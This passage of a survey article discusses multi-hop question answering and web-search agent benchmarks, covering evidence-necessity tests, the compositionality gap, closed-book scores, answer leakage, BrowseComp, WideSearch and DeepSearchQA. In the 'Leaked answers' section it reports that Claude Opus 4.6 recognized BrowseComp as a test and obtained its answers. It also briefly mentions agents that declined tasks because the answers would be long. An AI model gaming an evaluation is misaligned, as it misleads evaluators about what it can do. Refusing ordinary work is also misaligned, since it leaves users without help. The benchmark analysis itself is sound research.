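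*WildGraphBench* (2026) and *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) use a weaker check, rejecting a question if any single source is enough to answer it. This matches the third condition when there are two sources, but it can miss a redundant source when there are three. For example, the three-hop version by You and colleagues adds a third gold article, on Arminianism, to identify the theologian Jacobus Arminius. If the Wesleyanism article also named him, the third article would be redundant, but the question would still pass because no single article connects Amherst to Arminius.

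A source can also be necessary for finding the answer without being necessary for recognizing it. The article on the reserve adds little for a reader who already has the bonobo article, but someone searching all of Wikipedia needs it to learn that the animal is a bonobo. Accordingly, Min and colleagues' one-paragraph model fell from 67.1 to 38.4 F1 when it had to rely on a search of Wikipedia. Retrieving 500 paragraphs still gave only 39.1 F1, but adding the gold paragraphs raised it to 53.1. *CoverSynth* (2026) instructs a model that checks questions to count a passage as required if a searcher needs it to locate the answer, even when the passage with the answer makes sense by itself. This standard is arguably more useful for agents, which have to search, but a test that gives the judge the sources doesn't measure whether each one is needed to find the answer.

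### Removing evidence from current models

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran the removal test on the older datasets with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other two datasets, and removed one piece of gold evidence at a time. As a control, they removed a similar amount of background text instead. The figures are averages over the three models.

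| Dataset | Accuracy with all text | Accuracy with background text removed | Accuracy with one gold piece removed | Removals that turned a correct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |

The last column shows what Tao and colleagues call the behavioral necessity rate. They calculate it only on questions that the model answers correctly when given all the text, and they weight each question equally, regardless of its number of hops. A piece of evidence is conceptually necessary if the answer can't be derived from the remaining documents, and behaviorally necessary if a particular model fails without it. Evidence can be conceptually necessary but not behaviorally necessary, for example because the model remembers the missing fact.

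Even on MuSiQue, whose filter stopped the models of 2021 from skipping a step, the models of 2026 answered correctly after nearly three quarters of the removals. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, Tao and colleagues deleted only the supporting sentences, so other sentences in the same paragraph may have helped the models answer.

They then rebuilt the MuSiQue questions by replacing the names with invented ones, so that memory would be of little use, splitting some facts into several statements, and adding complete paths to wrong answers. In their example, the question depends on a manuscript by a man's son, which is in one museum. The text also describes a manuscript by the man's nephew in another museum, so a model can't simply pick the only museum mentioned. The behavioral necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with all the text stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%.

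On a subset of 73 questions, rewriting the correct path raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the false paths raised it to 91.3%. This suggests that a lack of plausible wrong answers was a major source of shortcuts, as it had been in 2019. The changes also make the questions less realistic, since people rarely ask about invented relatives and museums.

### Limits of the test

The result depends on the model used as the judge. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated their filter on MuSiQue's validation questions, using models trained on the finished dataset, only 79.0% of the later steps passed. Stronger models tend to reject more questions because they can answer more of them from partial evidence. A weak model can wrongly accept a question because it misses a shortcut, or wrongly reject a sound one because it can't answer it even with all the evidence.

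Lucky guesses can also make the test reject sound questions, especially comparisons. The test keeps a question such as which of two stars is hotter only if the judge fails to answer it correctly with no articles and with either article alone. A judge that guesses at random each time will be wrong in all three runs only one time in eight, so the test would discard most sound comparison questions. If the judge declined to guess, the test would keep them all. Repeating each run and comparing success rates would reduce this problem, but most of Tao and colleagues' necessity rates also rest on one run per condition.

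A question can pass automatic checks even when its evidence doesn't make sense. Two researchers reviewed about 450 questions that had passed WebDetective's automatic checks and kept 200. They commonly rejected questions because the chain lacked logical links or didn't address the question, or because the wording hinted at the path. You et al. describe a similar fault in MuSiQue. One question asks for the spouse of the performer of the album *Green*. The first gold paragraph names the performer, Steve Hillage, but not the answer, Miquette Giraudy. The second, about Giraudy, calls Hillage only her "partner". A lenient judge would accept this evidence as sufficient, but an agent starting from the album has no clear route to Giraudy's page.

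The most serious limit for agents is that the test covers only the recorded documents. In WebDetective's running example, the agent must name the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. The recorded chain goes from Cornes to his brother, then to the brother's stepmother, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes. Each fact may be necessary within that chain, but on the open web, one page about Kane Cornes could name his father. WebDetective started from single-hop Wikipedia questions and removed the direct link to the answer before looking for a longer path. To keep agents from using a direct link, it masks pages in a closed copy of Wikipedia.

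Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *FORT-Searcher*. The minimum number of searches a question requires depends on the shortest route to evidence that identifies the answer, even if the question's author didn't intend that route. If a query written from the question alone returns such evidence, the minimum is one search, however long the intended chain. This can happen when one page covers several clues or when a single clue is distinctive enough to identify the answer.

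They ran the same agent on several sets of search questions. On one set, OpenSeeker, successful runs averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the correct answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds (a round can include several calls). The agent may have needed many of the later calls to confirm the answer, so its early appearance doesn't prove that one page was enough. Establishing that would require checking whether the page identifies the answer by itself and, on the live web, repeating the check as pages change.

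## How much can a model answer from memory, and what does that do to the test?

An agent that reaches the right answer after two or three searches may have opened a page that covers several clues at once, or it may have been able to answer from memory before it started. Language models retain many facts from their training text, so a test of chained searching also tests memory, to a degree that differs between models. A model that can recall every fact needed for a multi-hop question may still fail to answer it from memory, because it must also combine those facts.

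### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked models two-hop questions and, separately, the two single-hop questions inside each one. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts:

gap = (both single-hop answers right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single-hop answers right)

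If a model knows both facts needed for 80 of 100 questions but combines them correctly for only 48 of those 80, the gap is 32/80, or 40%. A larger model might know both facts for 95 questions and answer 57 of them correctly, which is nine more correct answers but the same 40% gap. Press and colleagues found that bigger models in the GPT-3 family knew more facts, but the gap stayed at around 40%.

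Press et al. also wrote Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions that a popular search engine answered wrongly even though Wikipedia contained both facts. To narrow the gap between knowing two facts and combining them, they introduced self-ask, a prompt whose worked examples lead the model to write and answer follow-up questions until it can answer the original. Asked for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, a model using self-ask would first write "Who directed *Jaws*?", answer "Steven Spielberg", and then ask when Spielberg was born. Self-ask narrowed the gap and also let a search engine answer the follow-up questions in place of the model, much as search agents do now.

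### Answering without written reasoning in 2025 and 2026

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap again in newer models, using four tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author. Among Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but it didn't improve between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion model. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons before it answers, had a gap of 18%. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the GPT-3 results because two of the four tasks involve translation or arithmetic instead of facts about the world.

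Greenblatt (2026), *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, shows a clearer improvement from older to newer models. "No-CoT" means no chain of thought, so the model must answer without writing any steps. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Each question template has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

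The Opus 4 and Gemini figures come from runs with filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question that lets the model do more computation before it answers. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. The Gemini results are also less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt rejected any response that showed reasoning, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had substantially inflated the scores.

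Missing knowledge explains little of the failure. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single facts correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first, but without reasoning it did worse on the full questions than Opus 4. Models also did better when they recalled several independent numbers and added them up than when each fact depended on the one before, even though adding also requires every fact. Parallel questions seem easier than sequential ones even when models answer from memory.

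A newer study, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026), tested open models with reasoning switched off. The researchers built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, 200 for each length, and scored a model on a chain only if it could state every fact in the chain individually. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models they tested answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

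The same models did far better when the prompt stated the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave the people and things in each chain invented names, so the models could not answer from memory, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. The models then answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions, although the best of them answered only 29% of six-hop questions. This helps explain why searching works so well even for a model that already knows the facts, because each page an agent reads puts a fact into the context, where the model can combine it with others much more reliably than it can from memory.

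| Study | Models | Reasoning before the answer? | Two-hop questions missed with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3 family | No | About 40% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025 | GPT-4o | No | 49% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025 | o4-mini | Yes | 18% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | No | 41% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 31% |
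| Detkov and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron | No | 36% to 63% |

The questions differ too much to read the table as a trend, but it shows no sign that the gap has closed for models that answer immediately. The gap is much smaller when models reason first, and Opus 4.5's 96.8% on Greenblatt's questions leaves little of it there. In *Omanic* (2026), models that answered every single-hop step correctly still got only about 60% of the multi-hop questions right when they answered directly. Writing out the steps raised scores, but reasoning can't supply a missing fact, and the benefit shrank with each fact the model lacked, to about zero when it lacked three.

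Smaller models may struggle even when the text contains all the information they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year. No model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (word pieces), reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing.

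### Right answers that skip a step

A correct two-hop answer doesn't prove that the model took two steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" without working out the year, because her name and the country often occur together in its training text. They therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together during training.

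Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the missing step inside a small Llama 3 model by translating its intermediate layers into words. When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up in the layers first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not show up, even when the answer was right. The name may have been present in a form the method can't read, or the model may have linked the film directly to the year. Other studies of models' internals, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes, found instead that a model often retrieves the bridge entity correctly but doesn't use it in its later layers.

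Teaching a model invented facts rules out such associations. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. However, Greenblatt cites the same study for the point that models seem to handle facts learned in this kind of extra training differently from those learned in their original training. The failures may therefore understate what models can do with ordinary knowledge.

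### Closed-book scores on search tests

Agents normally write out their reasoning, so they can work through a chain from memory as well as by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which appeared in May, measures how far this goes on existing tests. Its makers removed all tools from six models and gave them questions from four benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. They counted a question as answered if any one of four attempts was right. By this measure closed-book scores ran from 20.4% to 62.0%, with an average of 38.9%. (Closed-book scores on AgentHop, which has agents look for research papers, range from 18% to 49%.)

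Counting a question as correct if any of four attempts is right lets lucky guesses raise the score. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open model, had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, at 44.5%. Its share of correct single attempts could be anywhere from about 11%, if it answered each of those questions correctly only once, to 44.5%, if it answered them correctly every time.

Even so, the comparison shows that models with similar final scores can gain different amounts from search. With search, again counting the best of four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 reached 73.0% on BrowseComp and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 69.8%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 points for DeepSeek, which scored only 20.4% without it.

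A rough correction for memory is to estimate, among the questions a model could not answer without search, the share it answered with search. If *C* is the closed-book score and *A* the score with search, both in percent, this share is (*A* − *C*)/(100 − *C*). The share is about 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek, which reverses their order. The formula assumes that searching never makes a model miss a question it could answer from memory, but the next experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that this often happens.

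### What happens when search can't confirm the answer

For that experiment, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, and deleted every document that supported the correct answers. The agents could still search, but they would find only irrelevant or misleading pages. The average score over six models fell from 26.1% in the closed-book test to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. If the agents had answered from memory, they would have scored about as well as in the closed-book test.

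*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe, and go wrong when they find no confirmation. Part of the drop may come from the instructions. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess and commit to it, while the standard search-agent prompt told them to cross-check information across sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that drops a correct guess because it can't find support loses a point on the test, though many users would want it to drop the guess.

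The agents' search records are stronger evidence that they rely on memory. For each query, the researchers traced whether its key information first appeared in a retrieved document or in the model's reasoning. More than half of the queries came from the model's reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds, when the agent had more retrieved text to draw on. After an agent retrieved a supporting document, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. A query that comes from the model's reasoning may be a guess at the answer, but it could also be a sensible idea about where to look.

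### Questions about the last 90 days

LiveBrowseComp tries to keep models from answering its 335 questions from memory. It drew recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. It excluded famous events, which later training can add to a model within days, and anything whose answer might still change. Human writers then wrote multi-step questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built.

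Separate checkers rejected a question if they found older pages that could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

The answer doesn't have to be recent. In one example, the solver must identify a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and use its severity score to find an older flaw of the same type in an email marketing tool. The answer is the older flaw's year, 2020. A model might recall the older flaw, but it needs the 2026 record to follow the intended steps.

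Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models' average scores over four attempts ranged from 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) to 43.2% (GPT-5.4). These scores were 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than the same models' scores on BrowseComp, which ranged from 51.4% to 77.3%. The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since come out.

To check that the new questions weren't simply harder, the makers gave both sets to people who had written none of them and who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for a person with a search engine. They may not be equally hard for the agents, which all relied on one search service. If that service covers obscure new pages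 poorly, the agents' scores on the new questions would fall for reasons unrelated to memory.

The scores suggest that remembered answers are only part of the explanation. The table lists the six models that also took the closed-book test on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | Closed-book, best of four | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Drop with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 points |
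| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 points |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 points |

For every model except MiniMax M2.5, the drop is larger than the closed-book score, though only just for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For those models, losing the questions they could answer from memory would not explain the whole drop, especially as the closed-book scores count the best of four attempts. Partial knowledge could explain much of the rest. A model that can't name the answer may still be able to identify the festival, university or decade from the clues, and so search in the right place. It has fewer such leads for recent and obscure events. Gaps in the search service's coverage could also contribute to the drop.

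The models' rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but beat five of the other ten models on LiveBrowseComp. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

### Guess-and-verify

These experiments suggest a pattern in which an agent names a candidate from memory and then searches only to confirm it. Asked for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, it would go straight to Spielberg's page without looking up who directed the film. On BrowseComp, agents finished a noticeable cluster of questions within very few rounds of searching, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. That cluster largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

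Guess-and-verify is often a sensible way to work. People do the same when they recognize a description and look up the name to make sure. It saves searches, and an agent that checks its candidate against every clue ends up with the same evidence as one that worked forward from the beginning. Where the agent started doesn't matter to someone who wants a correct, sourced answer.

The method becomes risky when the agent checks only part of the chain. A page that gives Spielberg's birth year confirms the last step but not that Spielberg directed the film. This does no harm with *Jaws*, but if two films share a title, an agent could return a well-sourced birth year for the wrong director. Memory can also be out of date, for instance about who runs a company, and a page from the same period as the training text would seem to confirm the outdated answer.

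If an agent's first guess is wrong, searching for support can keep the agent from correcting it. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *SciExplore* that search sometimes lowered accuracy because it reinforced reasoning that began from a hypothesis.

An agent that guesses an answer from memory and then verifies it can give the same final answer as one that follows the chain. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do on a company's internal files or last week's news, where it has nothing to guess from. To tell the two methods apart, evaluators need to run the same model closed-book and also read the agent's trajectory, the full record of its searches and reasoning, to see whether the answer first appeared in a document or in the model's own text.

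### Leaked answers

Answering from general knowledge, as in the cases so far, is not cheating. But a model may instead have seen the benchmark's own answers, either in its training text or during the search.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic tried to estimate how much of the model's BrowseComp score came from leaks in the training text. The model scored 86.9% with tools. It scored 24.0% with no tools and no separate thinking stage, but in some of its longer responses it reasoned toward the answer from what it knew. Among responses of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization. A short response can also be correct because the model recalled ordinary facts rather than leaked material, so the share due to leaks may well be lower.

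Whether benchmark material leaks during the search depends on which pages the agent opens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three grades of leak in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In the mildest, the search results include pages that belong to the benchmark, such as a site that hosts the dataset. In the next, the agent retrieves the question's wording or the passage it is based on, but not the answer. In the most serious, it retrieves the question together with its answer.

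Wang and colleagues tested mainly one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, the agent retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of these right, compared with 84.4% of the questions where it found only the mildest kind of leak. Attributing this gap to leaks assumes that the leaked questions are no easier than the others. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Copied exam questions probably leak more than questions written for a search benchmark, so these rates may not apply to multi-hop tests.

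An agent can also search for the test's answers. According to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* (The Decoder), Anthropic disclosed in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized BrowseComp as a test and obtained its answers.

The effect on the published scores was small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an improved check found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the run's score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent run, the check flagged eleven. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly.

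Blocking known pages stops only the leaks that someone has found. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment, publishing their full search records, and keeping test questions private or generating new ones. A closed collection such as WebDetective's masked copy of Wikipedia stops an agent from finding the answers online, but it can't remove what the model remembers.

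## What makes open-web questions hard besides the number of hops?

Two questions with the same number of hops can differ in difficulty for reasons besides memory. A question's wording may contain no useful search terms. The answer may be a table with hundreds of rows, or it may appear only in a video that text searches don't reach.

### BrowseComp and questions written backwards

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test agents on 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started with a fact they knew, made it the answer, and described it through details that wouldn't lead a searcher straight to it.

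Suppose a question gives four details about a person, each true of one in 30 people among a million candidates. If the details are independent, about 1,000,000 / 30<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.2 people fit all four, so together they nearly identify the person. But more than 33,000 people fit any one detail. Checking a candidate takes four look-ups, while finding the right one by working through everyone who fits one detail could take thousands. If only ten people fit each detail, the question would be easy, even though the answer would depend on the same number of documents.

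BrowseComp is hard for people too. They solved only 30% of its questions in the comparison with *LiveBrowseComp*, a later benchmark. To qualify to write questions for *LiveBrowseComp*, professional annotators had to solve only two of ten BrowseComp questions.

Someone who writes a question backwards from its answer knows that the answer fits every detail, but can't easily know that no other answer does. An agent may then lose a point for a different but equally valid answer. To reduce this risk, *LiveBrowseComp* used several language models to propose rival answers to its questions, and human checkers looked for any that met all the conditions.

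### Does BrowseComp still separate the strongest models?

BrowseComp scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, which collects results from elsewhere, listed OpenAI's Deep Research at 51.5%, GPT-5 at 54.9% and ChatGPT Agent at 68.9%. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5.

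The first three of these BrowseComp scores are too close to rank. With 1,266 questions, chance alone makes a score near 90% uncertain by about 1.7 points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,266)), and the three scores lie within 1.1 points of one another. Fable 5 is probably behind by more than chance would explain, but the way a laboratory runs the test can make a larger difference. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents worked together. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. The 5.3-point gain from adding agents is larger than the 4.1-point gap between the highest and lowest scores in OpenAI's list.

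The benchmark still separates weaker systems, such as the eleven older models that were also tested on LiveBrowseComp. But the best systems score close to the maximum, and some of the questions they still miss may have wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Memory and leaked answers also contribute to scores, so even a large gap between two models needn't reflect a difference in how well they search.

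### Three ways to word the same question

*Demystifying Deep Search*, the paper behind WebDetective, sorts questions by how much their wording reveals. It illustrates this with three questions whose answer is Graham Cornes, father of the footballer Kane Cornes.

| What the wording gives | Question | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The path ("path-hinting") | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | The person at each step |
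| Attributes of the target ("specification-hinting") | Which former footballer presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Which clue to search first, and who fits them all |
| Neither ("hint-free") | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Which links lead to the answer, and the person at each step |

The paper gives HotpotQA as an example of the first kind of wording and BrowseComp as an example of the second. WebDetective's questions contain neither kind of hint.

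If the question spells out the path, an agent on Kane Cornes's page knows to look for a brother. Otherwise, it has to choose among the links. If every page had 50 links, there would be up to 50<sup>3</sup> = 125,000 routes of three links each. An agent would try far fewer because it can concentrate on family members, but it still has to think of going through a brother's stepmother to reach a father. It also has to infer that the stepmother's husband is the father of both brothers, which isn't necessary when the question gives the path. That inference is only probable, since brothers can have different fathers.

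The hint-free question is hard only because WebDetective masks the direct route to the answer, so its difficulty depends on the document collection as well as the wording.

Leaving out the path also makes an agent's work harder to assess, because several routes may be valid. One WebDetective question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The recorded route goes from the novel that inspired the title to a single and then to the album. An agent could instead go from the novel to the band Belle and Sebastian and find the album in its discography. To allow for this, the evaluation also gives a language model the evidence that the agent visited and checks whether it is enough to answer the question.

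### Do attribute questions test only filtering?

*Demystifying Deep Search* argues that when a question describes its answer by attributes, the agent only has to find the one candidate that meets every condition, without having to discover which connections matter.

The Cornes example fits this description well. An agent could get a list of 5AA's presenters, keep the former footballers, and check whom they married. It could also start from Labor's 2007 candidates and look for one with a much older husband who had played football. Either way, one clue produces a manageable list and the others narrow it down.

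But filtering needs a list of candidates, and many attribute questions don't supply one. In *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), question checkers requested extra details, called "fingerprints", that confirm an answer without helping anyone search for it. For instance, a question might specify that a book contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. No catalogue lists books by their number of cat pictures, so the agent has to find the book some other way and then count. If most of a question's clues are like this, the agent spends most of its effort finding candidates, which is a kind of discovery.

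Agents' behavior on attribute questions doesn't look much like filtering either. Their search records on BrowseComp-Plus showed that they often start from their own reasoning, proposing candidates or places to look. The claim in *Demystifying Deep Search* therefore seems right for questions in which at least one clue yields a short list, but too broad for BrowseComp as a whole. A direct test would ask the same agent about the same target in all three wordings, using the same closed collection.

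Attribute questions can arise naturally. People who half remember a film or an old colleague describe them by the details they recall, though seldom with as many obscure ones as a BrowseComp question has.

### Tables with hundreds of entries

Each BrowseComp question has one short answer, but many practical requests require a lot of facts that are each easy to find. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 200 such tasks based on real users' queries, half in English and half in Chinese. One task is to find the minimum grades required by master's programs in civil engineering at the eight Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight. Another is to list the date, tour, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, which takes a table of 533 rows.

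The agent receives the column headings and must work out which rows belong in the table, then fill in every cell. A program matches the agent's rows to the reference table by a key column, such as the concert date, and compares the cells. Some columns are checked by exact match, and a model grades others, such as venue names. Wong and colleagues report F1 for cells and for whole rows, and a success rate that counts only perfect tables.

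Human annotators who tried 100 of the tasks needed an average of 2.33 hours and 44 web pages for each. The researchers had already discarded any task that took a person less than ten minutes or fewer than ten pages, and any that a model could complete from memory.

In 2025, almost no agent produced a perfect table. The best system, in which OpenAI's o3 directed several copies of itself, succeeded in 5.1% of attempts, though its F1 for single cells was 57.3%. People working alone succeeded 20% of the time, with a cell F1 of 82.4%, even though they could use any tool, including AI assistants. The human success rate is based on only 20 tasks, or about four perfect tables, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%.

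The agents struggled partly because they stopped too soon. A single o3 agent made about 13 searches and opened about six pages per task, far fewer than the 44 pages that people consulted. Agents left out correct entries more often than they included wrong ones. Wong and colleagues also describe agents that gave up after one failed search, and some that declined the task because the answer would be too long.

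### Why 95% recall rarely gives a complete table

Even a careful agent will find it hard to complete a long table. If it finds each item with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it will find 15.2 of the 16 universities on average, but the probability that it finds all 16 is 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 44%.

| Items required | Chance of finding all of them at 95% each | Recall per item needed for an even chance |
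|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44% | 95.8% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| 533 | Less than one in a billion | 99.87% |

The calculation covers only missing rows. The agent can also get cells wrong within each row, and a single extra row makes the table wrong. A sequential chain involves similar multiplication, but an agent that misses a link may be unable to find the later ones, while an agent that misses a row can still find the others.

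Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic. If one page lists all 16 universities' requirements and the agent finds that page 95% of the time, the table is complete 95% of the time. Real errors seem to cluster. WideSearch's English tasks average about 940 data points, so an agent that got each cell right independently at o3's rate would almost never produce a perfect table. A success rate of 5.1% means that a few tables were entirely correct while many others had large gaps.

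Wong and colleagues also ran one model, Kimi K2, up to 128 times on each task and kept the best score. Its cell F1 approached 80%, but on more than 80% of tasks, none of its attempts produced a perfect table. They conclude that individual facts are easy to find but that finding all of them is hard. The scores fit this conclusion, but choosing the best of 128 attempts requires the reference table, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

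The strict score is also sensitive to grading mistakes. The automatic grader's judgments matched people's about 98% of the time. That is good agreement for F1, but in a table of 1,000 cells, a single wrong judgment can make a perfect answer count as a failure.

Results from 2026 show progress on scores that give partial credit. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, on 100 WideSearch tasks. The agents designed for search averaged a cell F1 of 65.8%. Adding a full browser, which lets an agent click buttons and fill in forms, raised the score only to 66.0% and nearly quadrupled the text the model had to read. OpenRouter's best reported score on WideSearch is 84.0%, but that score also gives partial credit. Unless the remaining errors are concentrated in a few tables, most tables are still incomplete at that score.

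### Lists with no clear stopping point

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) combines multi-step search with list-building in a benchmark of 900 questions across 17 fields. Most of the difficulty comes from assembling a complete set of answers. One question asks which cities in the state where LaMotte established a fort have Amtrak stations. The agent first has to identify the state and then find every city that qualifies.

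Questions that ask for a complete list are hard because the agent can't tell when it has found everything. An agent looking for one person can stop when a candidate fits every clue. But if it is listing cities and has found eleven, failing to find a twelfth doesn't prove that there isn't one. It may stop early and miss some, or keep going and add cities that don't belong.

Gupta and colleagues score the agent's set against the correct set in two ways. Under the strict measure, an answer is correct only if the two sets are identical. The other measure, F1, applies the formula given earlier for words to items, where *P* is the share of submitted items that are correct and *R* is the share of correct items that the agent submitted. F1's penalty for padding a list with guesses can be mild, although Gupta and colleagues call it strict. If eight cities are correct, an agent that submits six of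 them and two wrong ones has *P* = *R* = 0.75 and an F1 of 0.75. An agent that submits all eight and four wrong ones has *P* = 0.67 and *R* = 1, for an F1 of 0.80. The padded list scores higher even though a user would have to remove a third of its items.

Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent did best in the paper, with an F1 of 81.9%. It returned the fully correct set of answers for 66.1% of questions. For 10.3% it found every answer but also included wrong ones, for 13.7% it found only some of the answers, and for 10.0% it found none. GPT-5 Pro was fully correct about as often (65.2%) but found no correct answers more often (14.1%). OpenRouter's figure of 77.0% fully correct for Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 suggests that agents have improved substantially on this measure since the paper.

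Agents also fail for reasons other than searching too narrowly. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found the spreadsheet with the data, reported that it couldn't open it, and stopped. On a question about freight in the European Union, the Gemini agent identified the right countries but estimated their tonnage and ranked them wrongly. Some of the questions name the source to use. One asks which US states had a road fatality rate below a certain level in two or more consecutive years, according to the national traffic safety agency. If the agency publishes the rates in one table, this is a single-hop question with a long answer, so width can make a question hard even when it needs only one source.

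*DeepWideSearch* tests chains and tables together, and reported in October 2025 that leading agents succeeded on an average of 2.39% of its questions. Filling in the tables may have been hard enough without the chains, since most agents scored near zero on WideSearch at about the same time, so the result doesn't show that depth and width make each other harder. The average also depends on the mix of questions, because the paper found that those made by adding depth to a wide task were significantly easier than those made by adding width to a deep one.

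### Video, scans and thirteen languages

In all these benchmarks, most of the evidence is text. Aji and colleagues released HyperBrowseComp in October 2026 to test searches that go beyond text and English. Native or highly proficient speakers wrote its 423 questions in 13 languages. About 64% of the questions need at least one source that isn't plain text, while 39% involve video and 30% involve scanned books or PDF files.

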